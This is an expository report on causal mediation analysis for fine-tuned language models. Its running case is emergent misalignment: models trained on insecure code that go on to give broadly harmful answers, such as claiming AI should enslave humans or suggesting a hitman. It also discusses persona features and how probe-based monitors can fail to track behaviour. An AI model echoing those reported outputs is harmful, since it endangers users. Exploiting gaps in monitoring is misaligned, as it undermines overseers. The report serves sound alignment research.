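# Causal mediation analysis of fine-tuning: testing whether an internal representation carries a change in behaviour

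## Fine-tuning, internal representations and the causal question

Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for dividing the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator, and the part that reaches the outcome by other routes. For example, a drug may lower the risk of heart attack by lowering blood pressure, and it may also act on the heart in other ways. The method estimates how much of the benefit comes from each route. When the method is applied to fine-tuning a language model, the cause is the extra training and the outcome is the model's later behaviour. The mediator is something the model represents internally, such as a tendency to play a villain.

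### How a transformer turns a prompt into text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. An activation is any vector the model computes at one layer and one token position.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at each position it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, and adds in a weighted mixture of what they hold. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites its input. If h is what enters the layer, then, leaving out some rescaling, the layer's output is

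h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h)).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting running sum, the residual stream, as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth it equals the original token vectors plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) points out that the model produces the next token from that vector alone, though attention has by then brought in information from the whole prompt. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

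An edit to the residual stream at one layer therefore reaches every later layer and, through attention, later positions. It can also affect later positions through the generated text, because each new token becomes part of the model's input, so changing one word early in an answer can change the rest.

### What fine-tuning changes, and what a feature is

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset, adjusting the model's weights so that the desired responses become more likely. In this report, the "base model" is the model just before the training change under study, and the "fine-tuned model" is the same model afterwards. Many papers reserve "base model" for a model with no chat training at all, but here the term also covers a finished chat model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

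Much of this research uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to each original weight matrix W and trains only B and A. For a square matrix 5,120 numbers wide, a rank-32 update has about 330,000 trainable numbers, compared with 26 million in the full matrix. An update this small can still affect most of the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) applied rank-32 updates to all the attention and MLP projections of its models, so practically every activation could shift.

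Interpretability researchers try to describe such shifts in terms of features, which are properties that the model represents internally, for instance that a text is in French or that a request is harmful. Many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers more often look for a direction in the space of activations. This is a fixed vector, and the activation's projection onto it measures how strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues make causal relevance part of their definition of a feature. That would assume what mediation analysis is meant to test, so "feature" here means a candidate whose causal role is still open. Barez and colleagues also warn that a direction which can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

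Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for finding candidate representations. A sparse autoencoder is trained separately from the model and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers then read the texts that activate each direction most strongly and guess what it represents.

Researchers test a candidate representation by intervening on it. Patching replaces an activation, or part of one, with its value from another run or another model. Ablation removes a direction or component from the activations, usually by setting it to zero or to an average. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations to push behaviour one way.

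### The running case: emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone permission to modify the copy. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out requests, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In some answers it asserted that AI should enslave humans, and in one it suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman.

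A second model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. Betley and colleagues dropped answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. The rate for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

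The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the request so that the user explicitly asked for code with vulnerabilities, for example for educational purposes. Fine-tuning on this version did not lead to similar misalignment, and neither did fine-tuning on secure code. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intent during training matters, as well as the content of the code.

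Schreiber and Goldstein note that the 20% figure comes from eight questions the original study chose after the fact because they showed interesting behaviour. The rate on its 48 pre-registered questions was 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently across random seeds, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The control can also fail. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on both versions of the code. The insecure version produced misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time and the educational version 4.5 to 8.0%, the reverse of the original ordering. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) examines an apparently instant cure, in which a few good examples erased the misalignment, and attributes it largely to a difference in response length between the datasets.

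Emergent misalignment is still a real phenomenon. Other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice, produce it in much smaller models at rates of up to 40%. But mediation analysis divides an effect into parts, and the size of this effect depends on the model, the training data and the questions. A statement that some feature carries "most of" emergent misalignment has no fixed meaning until all three are specified.

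### Cause, mediator and outcome

Training a model on insecure code can also change its answers to unrelated questions, such as questions about husbands. One hypothesis that Betley and colleagues discuss is that the same internal features drive many kinds of harmful behaviour, so training that strengthens one of them to produce insecure code also strengthens it everywhere else. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, identify a candidate in GPT-4o, a "toxic persona" feature.

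The hypothesis can be drawn as a diagram with three variables. The first is training, coded 0 for the base model's weights and 1 for the fine-tuned model's. The second is the candidate feature, measured as the strength of a direction at a chosen layer while the model processes a prompt. The third is behaviour, such as the share of misaligned answers on a fixed set of questions. The indirect path runs from training to the feature and from the feature to behaviour. A direct arrow from training to behaviour represents all other effects of the new weights on behaviour, including unidentified ones.

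The causal question is how much of the change in behaviour travels along the indirect path. Suppose fine-tuning raises the misalignment rate from 0% to 20%. If someone could return the feature, and only the feature, to the value it has in the base model, the rate might drop back to 0%, or it might stay at 20%, or land anywhere between. (The formal effects, which the next section defines, make this thought experiment precise.)

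Interpretability research uses mediation analysis widely, but the cause is usually a change in the prompt rather than in the weights, as in the studies surveyed in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024). In a typical procedure, described in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026), researchers run the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one. They then repeat the corrupted run with one internal state copied in from the clean run and measure how far this restores the correct answer. When the cause is fine-tuning, the two runs come from two different models. Fine-tuning may have changed both the layers before the feature, which set its value, and the layers after it, which respond to that value.

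The measured effect also depends on the comparison model. Schreiber and Goldstein define emergent misalignment as the difference between a model trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can make a model behave slightly worse. A comparison with the base model would include that general decline in the effect.

### Why three common findings leave the question open

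Papers that attribute a behavioural change to a feature tend to rely on some mix of three findings: the feature differs between the base and fine-tuned models, a probe can detect it, and steering with it changes behaviour. Each finding can hold even if the feature carries little or none of the change.

**The feature differs between the models.** This is evidence that training changed the feature, but not that the feature affects behaviour, because training changes many things at once. Wang and colleagues ranked the 2.1 million directions of a sparse autoencoder by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning and took the top 1,000. They still had to steer with each one to find the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary on the activations of both models and picked out the three directions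 most specific to the fine-tuned one. In most of their test cases, only the top-ranked direction affected behaviour when they intervened on it. In the models with emergent misalignment, two directions stood out, one controlling misaligned answers and the other controlling refusals. So even when a changed feature does affect behaviour, it may not be the behaviour under study.

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that a changed feature may be relevant to behaviour without being specific to the training in question. They ask for placebo controls that distinguish relevance from specificity.

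A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that property in a readable form, but the model doesn't necessarily rely on that information. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) illustrates this gap with earlier work that removed the readable direction and measured the effect on performance.

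In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a probe detects and what affects a model's answers. They studied a truthfulness probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. Using a sparse autoencoder, they ranked features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating these shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating equally large sets of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output more than removing the shared ones did, so a monitor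 built on the probe could register a large change while the answers barely changed. The study tested one probe on one task, and the difference was smaller in the robustness checks. On held-out statements, ablating the shared features flipped 12% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only features.

**Steering with the feature changes behaviour.** This is the strongest of the three findings because it comes from an intervention. It shows that behaviour responds to the feature at the strength the experimenter chose, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning ever moves the feature that far.

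In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering vectors with the changes that prompts produce in the same activations. They steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. The effective vectors were 77 times as large as the typical prompted change for the past-tense task and 26 times as large for translation. When scaled down to the size of the prompted change, they had little effect. The study changed prompts rather than weights, but the same reasoning applies to fine-tuning. It shows that successful steering can hide a mismatch with the model's natural changes, but not how common such mismatches are, because Shih and colleagues chose settings where steering worked well.

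A feature can differ after fine-tuning, be readable by a probe and change behaviour when steered, yet still account for little of the behaviour change that fine-tuning caused. Suppose fine-tuning raises a feature by one unit and the misalignment rate by 20 points. In the base model, adding 30 units of the feature also raises the rate by 20 points, but adding one unit, the increase that training caused, raises it by only half a point. The same one-unit increase may have a larger effect in the fine-tuned model, where later layers may have become more responsive to the feature, but testing this takes a further experiment.

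### What depends on the answer

Wang and colleagues propose monitoring features like the toxic persona for early warning of misalignment, and report that this feature sometimes signalled misalignment before their behavioural tests did. Such a warning does not strictly require the feature to mediate the misalignment, because a side effect can also be a useful sign. But a side effect is only as reliable a sign as its link to the harm, and a new dataset or training method can break that link. If much of the change in behaviour bypasses the feature, a model can become misaligned while the feature's activation stays flat.

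Blocking a feature, by holding it at its old value during or after training, prevents only the part of the behavioural change that passes through that feature, however well the feature predicts the rest. It also removes any other effects the feature carries. When Nadaf blocked a small set of directions throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, but the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach also disappeared.

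## Direct and indirect effects of a training change

Mediation analysis treats the model's weights and the candidate feature as two switches and asks what happens when only one of them moves. Let w stand for the weights, coded 0 and 1 as before, and let M(w') be the value that the mediator takes under weights w'. Then Y(w, M(w')) is the behaviour of a model that has weights w but whose mediator has the value it would take under weights w'. There are four combinations:

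- Y(0, M(0)) is the base model as it stands.
- Y(1, M(1)) is the fine-tuned model as it stands.
- Y(0, M(1)) is the base model with the feature at its fine-tuned value.
- Y(1, M(0)) is the fine-tuned model with the feature back at its base value.

Y can be any measurable aspect of behaviour, such as whether an answer is misaligned. The effects are averages over prompts and sampled answers. M(w') has a separate value for each prompt, so a mixed combination combines one model's run on a prompt with the feature's value in the other model on the same prompt.

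In medicine, the mixed combinations cannot be observed, because no patient can be both treated and untreated at the same moment. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a randomised crossover trial, which gives each patient the treatment and the control in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. With language models, a researcher can run both sets of weights on the same prompt and copy the feature's value from one run into the other. This produces the mixed combinations experimentally, provided the copying changes only that feature.

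### Direct effects: controlled and natural

A direct effect is what the cause does while the mediator stays the same, and the definitions differ over what "the same" means. The controlled direct effect imposes one chosen value m on the mediator in both models:

controlled direct effect at m = average of Y(1, m) − Y(0, m).

For example, a researcher could set a direction to zero in both the base and fine-tuned models, then compare their misalignment rates. Each value of m has its own controlled direct effect.

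The natural direct effect leaves the mediator, on each prompt, at the value it has in the base model:

natural direct effect = average of Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)).

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) traces the controlled direct effect to a 1986 paper by Robins. Robins and Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992 and called it the "pure" direct effect. Judea Pearl adopted their definition in 2001 and renamed the effect "natural".

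*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) distinguishes natural from controlled direct effects with an example about aspirin. A drug causes headaches, so patients on it tend to take aspirin, which may alter how well the drug works. One patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works for this patient only when aspirin is in the body. The drug's natural direct effect is zero for this patient, because the patient takes no aspirin when off the drug, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. The controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not zero, because the drug works at that dose.

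The two quantities are useful for different decisions. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin during the treatment needs the controlled direct effects, with and without aspirin. A manufacturer who wants to reformulate the drug so that it no longer causes headaches needs the natural direct effect, because people will still take aspirin for headaches that have other causes. In fine-tuning, the reformulated drug corresponds to training that leaves the feature at its base-model level. A villain-like feature may be active in the base model for a good reason, such as a user's request for a villain's speech. That activity is preserved when estimating the natural direct effect, but removed when the feature is set to zero to estimate a controlled direct effect.

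On a single prompt, the natural direct effect equals the controlled direct effect with the feature held at its base-model value for that prompt. Its average over prompts can therefore combine controlled effects at different feature values. Suppose the feature is off in the base model on nine prompts out of ten, and fine-tuning raises the rate of misaligned answers by 50 percentage points only where the feature is on. The controlled direct effect is then 0 with the feature off everywhere and 50 points with it on everywhere, while the natural direct effect is 5 points.

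A controlled direct effect of zero is weak evidence of mediation. Suppose the feature has the same value in both models, but the fine-tuned model gives harmful answers only when the feature is present. Setting the feature to zero in both models removes the whole difference between them, even though fine-tuning didn't change the feature's value and so the feature mediated none of the change in behaviour. Epidemiologists call the total effect minus the controlled direct effect the "portion eliminated", and it includes this kind of dependence as well as mediation.

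### Indirect effects and interaction

Indirect effects have no controlled version. Holding the feature still closes the path that runs through it, but, as Pearl points out, there is no variable that a researcher could hold still to close the direct path. Pearl's solution is to withhold the cause and move only the mediator. In the aspirin story, the patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have prompted. For fine-tuning, this means giving the base model the feature's fine-tuned value:

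natural indirect effect = average of Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

The comparison can also start from the fine-tuned model and return only the feature to its base value. Robins and Greenland call the resulting loss the total indirect effect:

total indirect effect = average of Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)).

The natural indirect effect measures how much of the behaviour the change in the feature can produce by itself. The total indirect effect measures how much of the behaviour depends on that change once everything else has changed too. Their difference is the interaction:

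interaction = average of Y(1, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)).

This part of the change occurs only when fine-tuning alters both the feature and the rest of the model. It is positive, for example, when fine-tuning has made the later layers more responsive to the feature.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Each cell holds the share of misaligned answers on a fixed set of questions.

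| | Feature at its base value | Feature at its fine-tuned value |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 2% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned weights | 12% | 40% |

The effects are differences between cells:

| Effect | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 40 − 2 | 38 |
| Natural direct effect | 12 − 2 | 10 |
| Natural indirect effect | 22 − 2 | 20 |
| Total indirect effect | 40 − 12 | 28 |
| Interaction | 28 − 20 | 8 |

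The "share mediated" is an indirect effect divided by the total effect. Here it is 20/38, or 53%, with the natural indirect effect, and 28/38, or 74%, with the total indirect effect. The figures differ because the total indirect effect includes the 8 points of interaction, which appear only when the feature and the rest of the model have both changed. The four cells don't determine which path those points belong to. Splitting them evenly would give 63%, but that is also a convention.

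The total indirect effect is the figure to use when considering a repair to the fine-tuned model, because returning the feature to its base value would reduce misalignment from 40% to 12%. Someone who claims that the feature is enough to make a model misaligned needs the natural indirect effect. Setting the feature to its fine-tuned value in the base model raises misalignment to 22%, a little over half of the way to the fine-tuned model's 40%.

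A common way to calculate shares starts with the direct effect. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021) ask what fraction of the benefit of quitting smoking, in preventing heart attacks, does not go through high blood pressure. They mean the natural direct effect divided by the total effect. In the invented example, this is 10/38, or 26%. We then attribute the remaining 74%, which includes the interaction, to the feature as mediator.

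Interaction can also account for the whole effect. Suppose the base model gives no misaligned answers, the fine-tuned model gives 40%, and both mixed models give none. The total effect is 40 points. The feature mediates none of it as measured by the natural indirect effect, which is 0, but all of it as measured by the total indirect effect, which is 40 points. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical version of this case from Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie. A drug activates proteins in the body, and the drug and the proteins then attack the disease together. Neither affects the disease without the other, so the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero although the drug works. A feature like this is necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient, and a single percentage can express only one of those facts.

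### When the parts add up to the whole

The total effect always equals the natural direct effect plus the total indirect effect. The proof adds and subtracts the behaviour of one mixed model, Y(1, M(0)):

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))].

The first bracket is the total indirect effect and the second is the natural direct effect. The identity holds on every prompt, so it also holds for the averages, and it requires no assumption about how the model works. In the example, 28 + 10 = 38.

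Going through the other mixed model, Y(0, M(1)), gives a second exact split:

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1))] + [Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))].

Here the first bracket is what Robins and Greenland call the total direct effect, 18 points in the example, and the second is the natural indirect effect, 20 points. Robins and colleagues credit both splits to the 1992 paper. Each split pairs a "total" effect with a "pure" effect, and the total effect includes the interaction.

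The two natural effects do not in general add up to the total effect. Replacing the total indirect effect in the first split by the natural indirect effect plus the interaction gives

total effect = natural direct effect + natural indirect effect + interaction.

So the two natural effects add up to the total effect only when the interaction is zero. In the example, their sum is 30 points, but the total effect is 38. The sum can also be too large. If the altered feature and the altered remainder of the model are each enough on their own to raise the rate of misaligned answers from zero to the full 40%, each natural effect is 40 points, and their sum is twice the total effect.

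A simple formula shows where the interaction comes from. For one prompt, suppose that

Y(w, m) = a + b·w + c·m + d·w·m,

and that fine-tuning moves the mediator from m₀ to m₁. The effects are then:

| Effect | Value |
|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect at m | b + d·m |
| Natural direct effect | b + d·m₀ |
| Natural indirect effect | c·(m₁ − m₀) |
| Total indirect effect | (c + d)·(m₁ − m₀) |
| Interaction | d·(m₁ − m₀) |

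Without the product term, d is zero, so the direct effects all equal b, whatever the value of m, and the two indirect effects are equal. Richardson and Rotnitzky explain that this is why earlier researchers using linear models did not need to distinguish controlled from natural effects. It is also why people who learned mediation from linear regression feel safe adding direct and indirect effects.

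In Pearl's theorem, the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from fine-tuned back to base. That reverse effect, Y(1, M(0)) − Y(1, M(1)), is the total indirect effect with its sign flipped. Subtracting it adds the total indirect effect, so the theorem is the same identity as the first split.

*CausalPrune* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for speeding up vision-language models by discarding unimportant image tokens. It defines a token's natural direct and indirect effects exactly as Pearl does, but still makes the mistake of equating the total effect with their sum. An appendix justifies this by cross-world independence, the assumption that behaviour under one setting of the cause is statistically independent of the mediator's value under another. This assumption helps with estimating the effects from data,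 but it does not remove interaction. Suppose M(w) = w and Y(w, m) = w·m, with no randomness. The assumption holds because constants are independent of everything, but as w goes from 0 to 1, the total effect is 1 and both natural effects are 0. The error does not undermine the paper's benchmark results, because the method ranks tokens by gradient-based scores that never use the sum.

### One name for two quantities

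"Natural indirect effect" has two meanings. Pearl uses it for what other writers call the "pure" indirect effect, which is measured here in the base model. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and many later authors use it for the "total" indirect effect, measured here in the fine-tuned model. In the worked example, one author could correctly report a natural indirect effect of 20 points and another could correctly report 28.

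The same conflict over names occurs in interpretability research. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studies patching between a clean and a corrupted prompt, with the clean prompt as the treatment. "Denoising" inserts a component's clean activation into the corrupted run and measures the pure indirect effect. "Noising" inserts the corrupted activation into the clean run and measures the total indirect effect. The paper follows VanderWeele in calling the total indirect effect "natural", on the grounds that noising is the more common procedure. In some of its tasks, the two measures ranked a model's attention heads quite differently, so confusing the names can change which components a reader thinks are important.

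Some papers avoid the problem by specifying which version they mean. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) calls both versions natural effects and distinguishes them with a treatment index. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* uses longer names, such as "pure natural indirect effect" and "total natural indirect effect". The documentation for the *mediate* command in Stata, a widely used statistics package, is less clear. Under a heading for Pearl's labels, it uses "natural indirect effect" for the total version and lists the quantity that Pearl gave that name as the "pure natural indirect effect".

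The names also depend on which model counts as the starting point. A safety researcher may well think of the base model as clean and the fine-tuned model as corrupted, so noising means inserting the fine-tuned value into the base model. In the notation used here, that measures the natural indirect effect with its sign reversed, although the researcher would call it the total effect. Checking which weights the model had when the feature changed is safer than relying on the label. The result is the natural indirect effect in Pearl's sense if the model had base weights, and the total indirect effect if it had fine-tuned weights.

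### When a share means little

The share mediated is a ratio with the total effect as its denominator, so it is unreliable when the total effect is small. Suppose the misalignment rate is 4% in the base model and 5% in the fine-tuned one, each measured on 1,000 independent answers. The 95% confidence interval for the total effect runs from about −0.8 to 2.8 percentage points. Because that interval includes zero, the share mediated could be almost any number, positive or negative. This problem could well arise in studies of emergent misalignment, since some models, such as Nadaf's, give misaligned answers only a few per cent of the time. The effects in percentage points, with their margins of error, are still informative in such cases.

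Shares also stop making sense when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. In an older example that Pearl uses, a birth-control pill may cause blood clots directly but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves cause clots. Fine-tuning could similarly strengthen a harmful feature and, by another route, make the model refuse more requests. If the rate of misaligned answers is 20% in the base model, 25% in the fine-tuned model, and 5% in the fine-tuned model with the feature at its base value, the natural direct effect is −15 points and the total indirect effect is +20. The total effect is +5, so the feature mediates 400% of the change. With a direct effect of +20 points and an indirect effect of −15, the share would be −300%. In teaching slides, Shellenberger (2024) warns against using the proportion mediated on its own as evidence for or against mediation.

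Effects with opposite signs can also cancel in an average. A feature that raises misalignment by 20 points on half of the prompts and lowers it by 20 on the rest has an average indirect effect of zero, even though it changes misalignment on every prompt. Averages for separate groups of prompts would reveal this cancellation, which would not show up in the overall share.

Finally, the share depends on the scale of the outcome. Pearl notes that a ratio could replace the difference in these definitions, though differences are far more common. Another option is log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a rate p. On that scale, the total effect in the worked example is 3.49, the natural indirect effect is 2.63 and the total indirect effect is 1.59. The shares are then 75% and 46%, compared with 53% and 74% in percentage points. The same four rates now give a natural indirect effect that is larger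 than the total indirect effect, and the interaction changes from positive to negative. Many patching experiments measure the difference between the scores of two possible next tokens, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so their shares are not comparable with those from counting misaligned answers.

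## Estimating mediation from measurements alone

In a trial of a blood-pressure drug, researchers observe Y(1, M(1)) in patients on the drug and Y(0, M(0)) in patients on the placebo. They never observe Y(1, M(0)), the outcome on the drug with the blood pressure the patient would have had without it, because no patient can be treated and untreated at the same time. Giving each patient the drug and the placebo in turn helps only if the first treatment has no lasting effect, and Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, note that such trials are rarely possible.

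Statisticians therefore estimate the missing average from the two groups they have. Some fine-tuning studies also measure a mediator without setting it, so they need the same assumptions.

### The mediation formula

Suppose that the trial assigns the drug at random and that nothing else affects both blood pressure and heart attacks. Pearl's mediation formula then gives

average of Y(1, M(0)) = Σₘ E[Y | w = 1, M = m] · P(M = m | w = 0).

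The first factor is the average outcome among treated patients whose mediator has the value m, and the second is how common that value is among untreated patients. If a background variable such as age affects both the mediator and the outcome, researchers apply the formula within each age group and then average the results across the groups.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Share with high blood pressure | Heart-attack risk if high | Heart-attack risk if normal | Overall risk |
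|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 60% | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| Drug | 20% | 8% | 4% | 4.8% |

Weighting the drug group's risks by the placebo group's blood pressures gives 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4%. The natural direct effect is 6.4 − 8 = −1.6 points and the total indirect effect is 4.8 − 6.4 = −1.6 points, so half of the drug's benefit passes through blood pressure.

Nobody in the trial was in the condition that the 6.4% describes. The calculation uses the 20% of patients whose blood pressure was high despite the drug to represent the 60% whose blood pressure would have been high without it, and these two groups could be quite different.

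### The assumptions behind the formula

This substitution requires cross-world independence, which means that Y(1, m) is statistically independent of M(0) for every m, at least among patients with the same background variables. Among such patients, knowing a patient's blood pressure without the drug must not help predict how that patient would fare on the drug with blood pressure fixed at a given level. The two quantities belong to different "worlds" because the patient takes the drug in one and not in the other. Andrews and Didelez conclude that nobody can verify the assumption, even in principle, without relying on other assumptions that are just as problematic.

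To illustrate the problem, they consider knee-replacement surgery, which may improve quality of life partly by increasing walking speed. They imagine a gene that damages natural knee joints and also makes surgical scars heal badly. Without surgery, the gene slows walking but causes no scarring. With surgery, it causes bad scarring but doesn't slow walking, because the joint is artificial. Walking speed is therefore unconfounded with quality of life within each group, and examining the groups separately would reveal no problem. But the people who would walk slowly without surgery are also the ones who would scar badly with it, so cross-world independence fails and the formula can give the wrong answer.

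Andrews and Didelez also give bounds on the natural direct effect that don't use the cross-world assumption. In the invented drug trial, these bounds are −8 and +4 points, so the direct effect could be harmful, or it could be a benefit more than twice the drug's total benefit of 3.2 points. The precise figure of −1.6 depends on the cross-world assumption.

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, state a condition that is easier to interpret, called sequential ignorability. It requires the cause to be as good as randomly assigned given the background variables, and the mediator to be as good as randomly assigned among units with the same cause and background. When researchers randomise the cause and want both versions of the indirect effect, this condition is equivalent to Pearl's.

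Randomisation guarantees the first part of the condition but not the second. Imai and colleagues reanalyse an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally as either a matter of free speech or a threat to public order. The public-order version made students rate public order as more important, and they were also somewhat less tolerant of the Klan, though the estimate for tolerance was imprecise. The original researchers thought students became less tolerant because they gave public order more importance. But they had randomised only the news report, and a student's political ideology could affect both attitudes. Imai and colleagues stress that even a randomised experiment can't test the condition directly, so they recommend calculating how the result would change under different amounts of hidden confounding.

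Researchers also cannot make the cross-world assumption true through experimental design. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, points out that they would have to randomise the mediator, which would prevent them from observing the cause's effect on it.

A popular alternative is to estimate a different effect, called "interventional", which replaces each patient's own M(0) with a random draw from the distribution of M(0) among similar patients. This effect needs no cross-world assumption, but Miles shows that it can be non-zero when the mediator transmits no effect in any individual. The same can happen with prompts if fine-tuning raises a feature on half of them, where the feature doesn't affect behaviour, and leaves it unchanged on the other half, where raising it would change behaviour. The feature then carries none of the change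 in behaviour on any prompt, but randomly reassigning its fine-tuned values across prompts would change behaviour. Cross-world independence is still debated. In *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, Nabi and Benkeser (2026) call it the most controversial of the standard independence assumptions and list several ways to avoid it, including splitting the cause into parts, which the next section covers.

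### Correlations across fine-tuned models

The simplest evidence from fine-tuning is a correlation across many fine-tuned models. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) constructed directions for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. Each direction is the difference between the average activations on responses that show the trait and on responses that don't. They fine-tuned two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a range of datasets and measured how far each fine-tune had moved the activations along each direction. This shift correlated with how strongly the fine-tuned models expressed the trait, with coefficients from 0.76 to 0.97 depending on the trait and the model.

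That is good evidence that the shift can predict the trait, but a correlation of 0.97 doesn't mean the direction carries 97% of the effect. The shift along one trait's direction also correlated with the expression of other traits, with coefficients from 0.34 to 0.86. Chen and colleagues intervened on the directions in other experiments, including during training, but they measured these correlations without intervening.

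Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a similar pattern when they varied the fine-tuning method rather than the data. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and compared the overall shift in its activations with a "persona" direction that separates misaligned from aligned responses, using the cosine between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

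| Training method | Cosine with persona direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.17 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| All weights updated | −0.10 | 0.3% |

We would expect this ordering under mediation. But the rank of the update also affects everything else the model learns, and higher ranks tended to produce more insecure code. The comparison is also partly circular, because Drake and Eberstadt estimated the persona direction from misaligned LoRA models, including some they then measured against it.

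### How a bystander feature can look like a mediator

Training on one dataset shifts many features at once. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that between 7% and 27% of sparse-autoencoder features shifted after fine-tuning, although a small fraction accounted for most of the total shift. In the misaligned models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while features for refusal and empathetic language fell. Any of these features would correlate with misalignment if we compared the models before and after training.

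Behaviours also shift together. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used prompting and fine-tuning to push three models towards each of 24 traits and measured the effect on all the others. The typical side effect on another trait was about a quarter the size of the intended change. Fine-tuning for cooperation, for example, made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Some of the changes occurred whichever trait was the target.

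Measurements alone can make a feature that has no effect on behaviour look like the full mediator. Suppose a dataset of strength d moves feature A by d units and feature B by 2d units. Each unit of A adds 5 percentage points to the misalignment rate, and B has no effect on behaviour. Four fine-tunes with strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 then have misalignment rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, and B has shifted by 2, 4, 6 and 8 units. The correlation between B and misalignment is exactly 1, so a regression on B would attribute the entire effect to B, at 2.5 points per unit. Adding A to the regression wouldn't help, because A is always half of B and the regression can't separate their effects. Sequential ignorability fails here because the models with more B also have more A.

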